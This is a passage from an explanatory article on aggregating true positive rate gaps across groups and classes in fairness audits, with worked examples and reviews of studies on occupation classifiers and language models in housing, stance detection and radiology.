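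All of these fit a two-step scheme. The auditor starts from a table with one row per class and one column per group, where $M_{c,g}$ is the TPR of class $c$ in group $g$. Group-wise aggregation turns each row into one number, $\beta_c$. Class-wise aggregation then combines these numbers into a single score, $\delta$.

The score depends on whether an auditor averages over the classes before or after comparing the sexes. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 60% of female surgeons, but 60% of male nurses and 90% of male surgeons. Averaging over the classes first gives 75% for both sexes and therefore no gap, while comparing the sexes within each class first gives a gap of 30 percentage points in both classes. Han and colleagues add that averaging over classes within one group essentially measures how well the classifier performs on rare classes.

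### From groups to one number per class

The TPRs below are invented. The four groups are the ones Han and colleagues use for a collection of online biographies: women and men from wealthy countries, and women and men from the rest of the world.

| True class | Women, wealthy countries | Women, other countries | Men, wealthy countries | Men, other countries | Mean, $\bar M_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
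| Surgeon | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Physician | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Nurse | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Five common formulas give these results, with $G$ for the number of groups.

| Group-wise aggregation | Formula for $\beta_c$ | Surgeon | Physician | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | $\max_g M_{c,g}-\min_g M_{c,g}$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
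| Largest deviation from the mean | $\max_g \lvert M_{c,g}-\bar M_c\rvert$ | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mean deviation | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \lvert M_{c,g}-\bar M_c\rvert$ | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Worst group's score | $\min_g M_{c,g}$ | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Lowest ratio to the mean | $\min_g M_{c,g}/\bar M_c$ | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The difference between the largest and smallest true positive rates depends only on the best-served and worst-served groups, so it is the same for surgeons and physicians. Among surgeons, one group has a lower rate than the other three, while among physicians the groups of women all have lower rates than the groups of men. The mean deviation is higher for physicians because it counts every group's distance from the mean.

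The largest deviation from the mean is higher for surgeons because one group's TPR is far from the others'. However, this measure can improve when the classifier recognises fewer women. If the TPR of female surgeons from wealthy countries also fell to 0.60, the class mean would drop to 0.70 and the largest deviation would shrink from 0.15 to 0.10.

The worst group's score is the only formula of the five that reflects how good the classifier is. It ranks nurses last, although all four groups have the same TPR. Han and colleagues connect it with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. They also give a real example in which it conflicts with measures based on gaps. They compared two versions of an occupation classifier, saved after five and nine rounds of training. For paralegals, the five-round version had smaller gaps between the groups but a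 substantially lower TPR in all four, so it does better when judged by gaps and worse when judged by the worst group's score.

Ratios express inequality in relative terms, and the result depends on the denominator. Han and colleagues divide by the class mean, which gives surgeons 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. Fairlearn divides the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. An auditor who applies a four-fifths threshold would therefore pass the surgeon class using the first formula but fail it using the second.

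Another option is to count the groups within some tolerance of the mean. With a tolerance of 0.10, three of the four groups pass for surgeons and all four pass for physicians. With a tolerance of 0.05, three still pass for surgeons but none pass for physicians. The count depends heavily on the tolerance and doesn't reflect how far outside the tolerance a group is.

### From classes to one score

The best-known class-wise method comes from Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, a paper on reducing race and gender bias in occupation classifiers. For each occupation $c$ in the set $C$, they subtract one group's TPR from the other's. They then take the root mean square of these gaps:

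$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathrm{Gap}_c^2}.$$

Squaring removes the signs, so a gap in favour of women in one occupation cannot cancel a gap in favour of men in another. The square root returns the result to the scale of the original gaps. Averaging the absolute gaps would be a simpler way to remove the signs and keep the scale, but Romanov and colleagues prefer the RMS because it gives larger gaps more weight, and they are "more interested in mitigating larger biases". They also report the maximum gap for readers interested in the worst case.

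When there are only two classes, the RMS and the maximum together determine the smaller gap, but they can't determine all the remaining gaps when there are 28. Romanov and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the Adult census records, where the classes are high and low income. The race gaps had an RMS of 0.120 and a maximum of 0.148, so the smaller one was about 0.083. The gender gaps had an RMS of 0.299 and a maximum of 0.303, so the smaller one was about 0.295. Both results are approximate because the RMS and maximum are averages over four training runs. The gender gap was almost the same size in both income classes, while the race gap was much larger in one of them.

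Han and colleagues place the common methods in one family, the generalised mean. For $n$ positive numbers $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and an exponent $p$, it is

$$\mathcal{M}_p(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the ordinary mean and $p=2$ gives the RMS. As $p$ goes to infinity, the largest value dominates the sum and the result approaches the maximum. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum. Raising $p$ raises the result unless all the values are equal.

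Two invented classifiers with four classes each show what is at stake.

| | Absolute TPR gaps of the four classes | Mean ($p=1$) | RMS ($p=2$) | Maximum ($p=\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Classifier B | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.151 | 0.30 |

Three of B's squared gaps are 0.0004 and the other is 0.09. They average 0.0228, so the RMS is 0.151. B looks slightly fairer than A by the mean, but about 1.5 times as unfair by the RMS and three times as unfair by the maximum. B ranks as fairer only when the exponent is below about 1.15, where large gaps get little or no extra weight.

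The RMS exceeds the mean here because B's gaps are uneven. In general, the square of the RMS equals the square of the mean plus the variance of the gaps. An RMS score can therefore rise because the gaps are larger on average or because they are more uneven, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Choosing $p$ means deciding how many small gaps are as bad as one large gap. With the mean, a gap of 0.30 in one class counts as much as gaps of 0.10 in three classes. With the RMS, it counts as much as gaps of 0.10 in nine classes, since 0.30² is nine times 0.10². With the maximum, no number of smaller gaps can outweigh it. Romanov and colleagues' reason supports an exponent above 1, but not 2 in particular. A hospital that considers a 30-point gap in any diagnosis unacceptable should look at the maximum, whatever the RMS is.

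The right exponent also depends on whether high numbers are good or bad. A high exponent gives more weight to the largest values. For gaps, these are the worst cases, but for TPRs they are the best-served groups, so the exponent for TPRs has to be low or negative. Han and colleagues mention a public competition on detecting toxic comments that combined group scores with $p=-5$. For the four surgeon TPRs above, that exponent gives 0.71, between their mean of 0.75 and their minimum of 0.60.

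### How much should each class count?

The formulas so far give every class the same weight, however many people belong to it. Language researchers call this macro-averaging. The alternative is to weight each class by its share of the people. Both are cases of the weighted generalised mean,

$$\mathcal{M}_{p,w}(v)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1,$$

where equal weighting sets every $w_i$ to $1/n$. (Han and colleagues print an additional factor of $1/n$ in front of the sum. With weights that already add up to 1, it would make the result too small for a positive $p$ and too large for a negative one.)

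Suppose that 1% of the people in the example belong to the fourth class, where B has its gap of 0.30, and 33% belong to each of the other three.

| | Mean, equal weights | RMS, equal weights | Mean, by frequency | RMS, by frequency | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Classifier B | 0.09 | 0.151 | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.30 |

B is less fair than A by the unweighted RMS, but much fairer when the classes are weighted by frequency. B would be worse than A on the weighted measure only if the fourth class held more than about 11% of the people. The maximum stays at 0.30 because it depends only on the gaps.

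The difference can be even greater in real data. In the biographies that Han and colleagues use, the training set contains 21,715 professors and 221 rappers. If the evaluation data has the same proportions, frequency weighting gives professors 30% of the total weight and rappers 0.3%. Equal weighting gives each occupation 1/28, or 3.6%, so one rapper influences the score as much as 98 professors.

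Equal weighting fits the idea behind TPR parity for every class, which treats each occupation as a separate opportunity. A site that recognizes female surgeons less often than male surgeons treats those women unfairly, however few surgeons there are. Frequency weighting measures roughly how large a gap a typical user faces. It also makes the score less dependent on rare classes, whose TPRs are the hardest to estimate. Neither choice is neutral, and readers can't tell which one was used if a paper reports "the average gap" without naming the weights.

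The original two-class definition of equality of opportunity gives the favourable class a weight of 1 and the unfavourable class a weight of 0. Han and colleagues call this binary aggregation.

Groups can also have unequal weights. If the mean is the plain average of the groups' TPRs, deviations from it treat small and large groups alike. Han and colleagues cite earlier work that gives larger groups more weight, which reduces the influence of the minorities an audit may be meant to protect.

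### One name, several formulas

Papers that report a "TPR gap" often take the RMS over classes, but the calculation within each class varies. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses the absolute difference between two groups, as Romanov and colleagues in effect do. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) adds up every group's deviation from the overall TPR, which is the share of all people in the class whom the classifier recognises. The 2023 survey by Han and colleagues lists the mean deviation. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses twice the standard deviation of the groups' TPRs.

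With two groups, most of these agree. Call the TPRs $a$ and $b$ and the distance between them $d$.

- The absolute difference is $d$ by definition.
- The overall TPR is a weighted average of $a$ and $b$, so it lies between them. The two deviations from it therefore add up to $d$, whatever the sizes of the groups.
- Each TPR lies $d/2$ from the midpoint, so the standard deviation is $d/2$, and twice that is $d$.
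- The mean deviation is the sum of the deviations divided by two, so it is $d/2$.

Only the mean deviation differs, and it is half as large as the others. Taking the RMS over classes preserves this factor, so a classifier that scores 0.16 by the absolute difference scores 0.08 by the mean deviation. The two measures are easy to confuse when reading the literature, because the 2023 survey cites Shen and colleagues as its source for the mean deviation, although their evaluation formula is the plain difference. Their training objective does add up deviations from the class average, which may explain the citation, but these are deviations in the classifier's loss, not its TPR.

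Shao and colleagues calculate the standard deviation by dividing by the number of groups before taking the square root. Many statistics packages divide by one less than the number of groups by default. With two groups, that would make the result about 1.41 times as large as it should be.

With more than two groups, the formulas give different scores. Suppose all groups are the same size and all have the same TPR except one, whose TPR is 20 percentage points lower.

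| Group-wise aggregation | 2 groups | 4 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum of deviations from the overall TPR | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Twice the standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Mean deviation | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.036 |

As the number of groups grows, the sum rises towards 0.40, while the standard deviation and the mean deviation fall towards zero. With ten groups, the largest value in the table is ten times the smallest.

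Dividing the same people into more groups can also increase the sum. In the physician row above, the classifier recognises 65% of women and 85% of men, regardless of country. An auditor who compares only women and men gets a sum of 0.20, while one who also splits them by country gets 0.40. The other three formulas return the same value for both audits if the groups are equally large.

The sum also depends on how large each group is within the class. For the surgeon row, it is 0.30 if the four groups are equally large. If women from other countries make up only 5% of surgeons and each group's TPR stays the same, the overall TPR rises to 0.79, close to that of the other three groups, and the sum falls to 0.22.

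Published figures differ partly because of the number of groups compared. One common test asks a classifier whether a tweet is happy or sad and compares tweets in African-American English with tweets in Standard American English. For classifiers trained without any correction for bias, Shen and colleagues report a gap of 40.2 percentage points, and the 2022 paper by Han and colleagues reports the equivalent of 38.8. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which uses the two-group difference, reports 39.0. With only two groups the formulas agree, and the results are similar. On the occupation biographies, however, Han and colleagues report 44.5 points and Shi and colleagues report 15.6. These two figures are not comparable, because Han and colleagues sum the deviations of four groups, while Shi and colleagues compare women with men. The formula may not explain the whole difference,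 since the four-way split may also reflect real differences between countries, and its smaller groups have less reliable TPRs.

Shao and colleagues double the standard deviation to put attributes with two values and attributes with more on a common scale. Their task is to predict whether an answer on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites is helpful, and they compare users by attributes including gender and country. With two groups, twice the standard deviation equals the difference between them. With more groups, the scales agree only roughly, because twice the standard deviation never exceeds the largest difference and equals it only when half of the groups are at each extreme. Before any correction, the score for five countries on the programming site Stack Overflow was 11.5 points, averaged over three language models. If a single class had that score, the best-served and worst-served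 countries could be 12 to 18 points apart, depending on where the other three lay.

The number of classes introduces a further ambiguity. With only two, as the previous section showed, a score over both classes mixes the TPR and FPR gaps. Shi and colleagues write out the relation for the RMS:

$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{TPR}}^2+\Delta_{\mathrm{FPR}}^2}{2}}.$$

The loan classifier from the first section has gaps of 0.30 and 0.20, so its RMS TPR gap is 0.255. The modified version, which satisfies equality of opportunity, still has an RMS TPR gap of 0.141 because its FPRs differ. Shi and colleagues point out that with three or more classes, the RMS summarises only the diagonals of the confusion matrices.

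Even scores in the same table may average over different classes. In *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) take the RMS of the TPR gaps over all $K$ classes, but the RMS of the demographic parity gaps over only $K-1$. A person's predicted probabilities add up to 1, so the last demographic parity gap follows from the others. With two classes, leaving it out doesn't change the RMS, because both gaps have the same size. With three, the result can depend on which class comes last. If the demographic parity gaps are 0.20, −0.10 and −0.10, leaving out the third class gives 0.158 and leaving out the first gives 0.10. The RMS of the TPR gaps needs all $K$ classes, because each class's TPR is based on different people and can't be worked out from the others.

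### One minus the gap

Researchers often plot fairness against accuracy and want higher to mean better on both axes, so the 2022 paper by Han and colleagues reports fairness as one minus the RMS TPR gap. The 44.5-point gap on the biographies becomes a fairness of 55.5%. This figure is not the percentage of people the classifier treats fairly, and it depends on every choice made in computing the gap.

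Subtracting the gap from 1 to get a parity score keeps the ranking of classifiers but can make improvements look smaller. Halving a gap from 0.10 to 0.05, for example, only raises the parity score from 0.90 to 0.95. The score can also fall below 0 if the gap is a sum of deviations over four groups, because that sum can exceed 1, while a difference between two TPRs cannot. If the four groups are equally large and a classifier recognises everyone in two of them and nobody in the other two, each group deviates by 0.5 from the overall TPR, so the sum is 2 and the parity score is −1.

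The subtraction from 1 also has to come last, after the RMS. Subtracting each of classifier B's gaps from 1 first gives parity scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.70. Their RMS is 0.918, which is better than A's 0.90. In the correct order, B scores 1 − 0.151 = 0.849, which is worse than A. The order matters because the RMS emphasises large values, and after the subtraction the large values belong to the fairest classes.

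### Toolkit defaults and the 0.1 threshold

Fairlearn's guide describes functions for demographic parity and equalised odds but names none for equality of opportunity. Under the two-step scheme, the toolkit's equalised odds difference subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest within each class, then takes the larger of the two differences. A single pair of groups in a single class therefore determines the score.

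The guide's code example shows how much this can matter. It contains 18 records in three groups, with TPRs of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, so the largest gap is 0.20. But the function returns 1.0, the worst possible value, because of the FPRs. One group has only one member outside the positive class, whom the classifier gets right, for an FPR of 0. Another group has two such members, and the classifier gets both wrong, for an FPR of 1. Anyone who read the output as a measure of equality of opportunity would mistake a moderate TPR gap, based on a few people, for the worst possible one.

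The multiclass function in Holistic AI's library, described in the previous section, averages the differences over all the cells of the confusion matrices, which makes it one of the most lenient options. The rule that a value below 0.1 is fair appears in the library's documentation, among other places, but Fairlearn's guide sets no such limit.

The 0.1 rule is a convention, not the four-fifths rule restated as a difference. A difference of 0.10 corresponds to a ratio of 0.8 only when the two rates are 0.50 and 0.40.

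The meaning of a fixed threshold also depends on the formula. With a threshold of 0.1, classifier B passes if the score is the mean of its absolute gaps (0.09) or their frequency-weighted RMS (0.036), but fails if it is their unweighted RMS (0.151) or their maximum (0.30). If there are two groups and the auditor uses the mean deviation, the unweighted RMS halves to 0.075 and B passes. A developer who is allowed to choose the formula after seeing the results can therefore usually find one that gives a passing score.

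### What to report with a score

Han and colleagues' 2023 paper offers a checklist for anyone who publishes a combined score. It asks for:

- the composition of the dataset, including how many people of each group belong to each class;
- the rate that the score compares, such as the TPR;
- the basic unit, meaning whether the score uses the rates themselves, gaps or ratios;
- the formula for group-wise aggregation and the reason for choosing it;
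- the formula for class-wise aggregation and the reason for choosing it.

Han and colleagues recommend building the score from the TPRs themselves if the priority is how well each group fares, and from gaps or ratios if the priority is equality between groups. A gap is on the same scale as the TPRs and is easy to see in a bar chart, while a ratio suits a rule stated in relative terms. Han and colleagues want people affected by the system, or policymakers, to have a say in the choice.

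Given the variants above, a report should also state whether "average" means the plain mean of the groups' TPRs or the overall TPR, and whether the classes have equal weights. A complete description might be "the RMS, over 28 equally weighted occupations, of the absolute difference in TPR between women and men", which rules out nearly all of the misunderstandings described here.

Han and colleagues also recommend publishing the confusion matrix of every group so that readers can compute whichever score they prefer. For $G$ groups and $C$ classes this takes $G\times C^2$ numbers, or 3,136 for four groups and 28 occupations. That adds very little to what a research team already has to store, since the test set in that case has about 40,000 records and the language model has about 100 million parameters.

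## What have measured gaps shown in practice?

Much of what researchers know about TPR gaps across many classes comes from one collection of online biographies. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built it for *Bias in Bios* (2019) to test whether a classifier that predicts people's occupations is correct equally often for women and men in the same occupation. Recruiters already browse candidates' websites to learn their occupations, and such a classifier could do this for them.

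### The biographies study

The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name and a job title, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". Sixteen snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2018 yielded 397,340 biographies in the 28 most frequent occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The job title in the opening sentence is the true label, and the classifier has to predict it from the rest of the text. The biographies are short, with a median of 72 tokens, or roughly 72 words.

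The paper inferred each person's gender from the pronouns in their biography. English biographies usually refer to their subject as "he" or "she", and the subject often wrote the text, so the pronoun is probably the one that person uses. The method allows for only two genders, and the paper acknowledges that this erases people who fit neither.

The team trained classifiers on 65% of the biographies, set 10% aside for validation and measured TPRs on the remaining 99,335. They compared three ways of turning a text into numbers:

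- A bag of words records which words occur in a biography and ignores their order.
- Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. The classifier receives the average over the biography.
- A recurrent neural network reads the words in sequence, in both directions, and learns how much weight, or "attention", to give each one.

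They ran each version twice, once on the full text and once after "scrubbing" it, which meant deleting first names, pronouns and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms.

With the full text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. As with surgeons, women tended to have the lower TPR in occupations with few women, and men in occupations with few men. The table gives the correlation between an occupation's gap (women's TPR minus men's) and the share of women in it. A correlation of 1 would mean the gaps lie exactly on a rising straight line.

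| Text representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions that change when gender words are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The last column comes from a separate test of the full-text classifiers. The team removed first names from the test biographies, swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", and counted the predictions that changed. Some women's biographies got the right label only after the swap. The bag-of-words classifier had originally labelled 14.7% of the female rappers in this group as models and 8.5% of the female pastors as teachers. The swap also corrected labels for men in other occupations. Of the male paralegals whose labels it corrected, the same classifier had originally labelled 7.1% as attorneys.

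Scrubbing narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, but some occupations still had very large gaps, and the correlations remained above 0.7. (A correlation shows how closely the gaps follow the share of women, not how large they are. Halving every gap would leave it exactly where it was.)

One reason is that a scrubbed biography still contains clues to gender. To test this, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed text. They used biographies of 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, so knowing the occupation would not help. Guessing would be right half the time, but the bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%. The network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier also gave "women" more weight after the pronouns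 were removed.

These results don't show why the texts differ. Men and women may describe the same work differently, or they may specialise in different parts of an occupation. If female surgeons did work resembling a physician's more often than male surgeons did, a classifier could miss a larger share of the women without using any clue to gender.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, tried to find which stage of training produces the gaps. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that is first trained on a large body of general text and then adapted to a task, a step called fine-tuning. For each occupation, they measured how strongly BERT associated it with "she" or "he" before fine-tuning, and what share of the biographies used for fine-tuning were women's. The share of women explained the ratio of women's to men's TPR better than the earlier association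 did. But fine-tuning on equal numbers of women's and men's biographies didn't change the ratios, so the share itself doesn't seem to be the cause. It is more likely a proxy for differences in how the biographies are worded.

### How unequal recognition compounds an imbalance

Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons whom the bag-of-words classifier correctly identifies. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that an under-represented group's share shrinks in this way whenever the group also has the lower TPR.

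Let $\pi$ be women's share of an occupation, and let $t_w$ and $t_m$ be the TPRs of women and men. The classifier correctly identifies a fraction $\pi t_w$ of the occupation who are women and a fraction $(1-\pi)t_m$ who are men. Women's share of the true positives is therefore

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi\, t_w}{\pi\, t_w + (1-\pi)\, t_m}.$$

The denominator is the overall TPR for the occupation, which is a weighted average of $t_w$ and $t_m$, so it is greater than $t_w$ if $t_w$ is the lower of the two. The fraction multiplying $\pi$ is then less than 1, so $\pi'<\pi$. For surgeons, women contribute 0.146 × 0.545 = 0.080 and men 0.854 × 0.71 = 0.606, which makes women's share 0.080/0.686, or 11.6%.

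It is often easier to work with the ratio of women to men:

$$\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{t_w}{t_m}.$$

The classifier multiplies this ratio by $t_w/t_m$, here 0.77, so the size of the effect depends on the ratio of the TPRs, not their difference. TPRs of 0.10 for women and 0.20 for men would halve the ratio of women to men, while TPRs of 0.80 and 0.90, also 10 points apart, would reduce it by only 11%.

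The group with the lower TPR loses share whether or not it is the minority. If it is the majority, the classifier moves the occupation closer to balance. The theorem assumes that women are in the minority because an existing imbalance gets worse only when the smaller group loses share. The correlations above matter more than the surgeon example alone because they show that the lower TPR usually belongs to the smaller group.

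The theorem covers only true positives. A recruiter who contacts everyone the classifier labels "surgeon" also reaches people who aren't surgeons, so the share of women contacted depends on the false positives too.

The loss can grow if people face such classifiers repeatedly. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the people recognised in one round become the only candidates in the next. They fitted a straight line to the neural network's gaps across occupations and used it to predict each round's gap from the current share of women. The next share depends on the ratio of the two TPRs, and the same gap can give different ratios (0.6 and 0.8, or 0.7 and 0.9), so they reported a range. In every starting scenario shown, the smaller group's share shrank further.

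If the surgeons' TPRs stayed at 0.545 for women and 0.71 for men, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6% after one round, 9.2% after two, 4.4% after five and 1.2% after ten.

The simulation supports the direction of the effect much better than its size, because its assumptions are strong. It assumes that nobody new enters the occupation and that nobody the classifier misses gets another chance. At the surgeons' rates, ten rounds would leave about 3% of the original men and 0.2% of the original women, so the occupation would nearly disappear. It also assumes that the classifier makes new errors each round. A fixed classifier would classify the same biographies the same way again, so a second round would remove nobody. Finally, the straight line describes differences between occupations, and the gap within one occupation may not change the same way as women leave it.

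*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examines a different feedback loop, in which developers train language models on text that earlier models generated. It tracks TPR gaps in the same 28 occupations from one round of training to the next, and its subtitle describes the result as bias amplification. Its combined score is the mean of the squared gaps, without the square root, so a gap of 0.10 in every occupation gives a score of 0.01, which readers used to the RMS could mistake for near-perfect parity.

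### Language models on the same biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a classifier on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies. Without this training, a developer can now give a general language model a biography and ask for the person's occupation. This is called zero-shot classification because the model sees no examples of the task. Such a model was not trained for the 28-occupation task on data where most surgeons are men, so it might have avoided the old pattern.

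In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted two of Meta's Llama models with a reduced version of the dataset.

| | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for women | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| Accuracy for men | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| RMS TPR gap over occupations | 28.5 points | 25.6 points |

Both models are about 6 or 7 points more accurate for women. Their RMS gaps, in which gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel, are about four times as large. Both RMS gaps are well above the 15.6 points that Shi and colleagues reported for a trained classifier. This comparison is only rough, because the two studies used different samples and rare occupations in a reduced dataset can inflate an RMS by chance.

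A gap of this kind could come from the wording of the biographies as well as from the models' gender associations. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) separated the two by holding the wording constant. They took 135 women's and 135 men's biographies from each occupation, with names and gendered pronouns removed, and inserted each of 470 first names into every biography. The names ranged from almost exclusively male to almost exclusively female. This produced 3,553,200 prompts for each of four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Phi-3.5-mini).

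Each name then has its own TPR in each occupation, based on the same 270 texts. For Llama, the correlation between a name's TPR and the share of people with that name who are women was −0.55 for pastors (24% women in the data) and 0.68 for dietitians (93% women). One text described the writer of a book of daily devotions for sports fans. The model labelled the writer a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, and a journalist when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. In another text, it labelled a nutrition coach a dietitian when the name was Bonnie and a personal trainer when it was Hunter.

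Because only the name differs, this is good evidence that the name itself changes the prediction, but it doesn't show by how much. A correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a difference of either one point or thirty between typical women's and men's names. The design also excludes the effects of wording that De-Arteaga and colleagues found in scrubbed text, so it measures only part of the gap a real system would have.

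*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports a larger comparison, of 16 open models on 30,000 of the biographies, but it measures the distance between the distributions of occupations predicted for women and for men rather than a gap in true positive rates. This is a form of demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier would violate on these data. SmolLM2-1.7B has a smaller gap than Gemma 3 4B (13.3% against 22.3%), but this does not show that it recognizes women's and men's occupations more equally, and it is right only 28.7% of the time, against 60.7%.

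The Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi models in the studies by Lin and colleagues and An and colleagues date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The results show that moving from trained classifiers to prompted language models did not remove the gaps, but we can't infer from them how large the gaps are in today's strongest models.

### Housing, political opinions and diagnoses

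Other audits have measured TPR gaps on tasks where language models might replace older software or human readers. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) worked with a charity that helps people living on the streets, using records for 471 clients to predict the best housing each would reach by 2021. The four classes were still on the streets, in another temporary place such as a hospital, in a shelter or transitional housing, and in permanent supportive housing.

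They wrote each client's record out as text and gave it to Llama models with 17 and 70 billion parameters. Some versions also received a summary of the notes outreach workers made after each meeting. For comparison, they trained a random forest on the records alone. They compared women with men, and White, Black and other clients with one another. They measured the distance between a group's TPR and the overall TPR for a class, and reported the mean and maximum distance.

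| Model | Accuracy | Mean distance from overall TPR | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 17B, zero-shot | 0.331 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Llama 70B, zero-shot | 0.232 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.702 | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with note summaries | 0.686 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| The same, with a hint about past housing | 0.686 | 0.060 | 0.470 |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.071 | 0.174 |

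The zero-shot 70B model has the lowest mean distance, but its accuracy is slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes. The zero-shot models tended to put clients in the shelter class whatever their situation, and a model that put every client in that class would have no gap.

Lee and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the fine-tuned model with note summaries, which was more accurate than the random forest and had smaller gaps. But when they told this model that the client's best housing before 2019 was the best predictor of the outcome, the largest distance rose from 0.097 to 0.470. They suggest that emphasising past housing brings back the effects of unequal access to housing.

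The test set is too small to support either finding firmly. It held 15% of the clients, or about 71 people. The dataset has four men for every woman, so about 14 of the 71 would be women, or three or four per class, and classifying one woman differently can move a TPR by 25 points or more. The accuracy difference between the two fine-tuned versions, 0.702 and 0.686, amounts to about one client. The pattern of lower TPRs for women than men is more credible because it appeared in most of the models, although they were all tested on the same small group of women.

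Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, asked five models, all from before 2025, whether social media posts were for or against a politician or a policy. The study grouped posts by the type of text rather than by who wrote it. It compared tweets that a program had classified as African-American English with tweets in Standard American English. It also sorted posts into four levels of complexity, using a readability formula based on sentence and word length.

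For each target and stance, one study measured the gap in true positive rate (TPR) by subtracting the TPR of the other posts from the TPR of one group of posts. It equalised group sizes and stances by drawing 1,000 balanced samples, then averaged the absolute gaps.

| Average absolute TPR gap | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 7B | FLAN-T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text complexity | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
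| Dialect | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The largest gaps were related to how complex a post's writing was. Mistral was up to 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply written posts than in other posts. GPT-3.5 and Llama too often classified complex posts as opposing gay rights. The averages don't show these cases, or that Falcon often erred in the opposite direction from the other models.

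The paper's abstract lists an association between African-American English and opposition to Donald Trump among the models' significant stereotypes, but its results section describes the dialect gaps as very small and attributes this association to FLAN-T5 alone. The dialect comparison uses 339 tweets per group. The marijuana result is based on even less data, since only about 180 of the dataset's 626 posts on the subject are opposed, and these are spread over four levels of complexity.

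Llama's low averages may also be misleading, because the model gave neither of the two permitted answers for 61% of the tweets in the dialect test. If such replies count as misses, they lower both groups' TPRs and leave less room for a gap between them.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tests the most recent models in any of these audits, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 286 published radiology cases. The researchers presented each case with eight combinations of race and sex and collected 123,552 answers. They found ten significant demographic differences in accuracy with a basic prompt and none when the prompt told the models to reason step by step. The study reports that Black patients were disproportionately affected, accounting for four of ten instances of lower accuracy. An even split among four racial groups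 would give two or three, so this is weak evidence of a pattern. The study also measures accuracy over all cases rather than a TPR for each diagnosis, so opposite gaps in different diseases could cancel out.

### Chest X-rays

Chest X-ray classifiers are an example of TPR gaps when one person can belong to several classes at once. A patient may have both pneumonia and a fracture, so the classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each finding, with its own cut-off.

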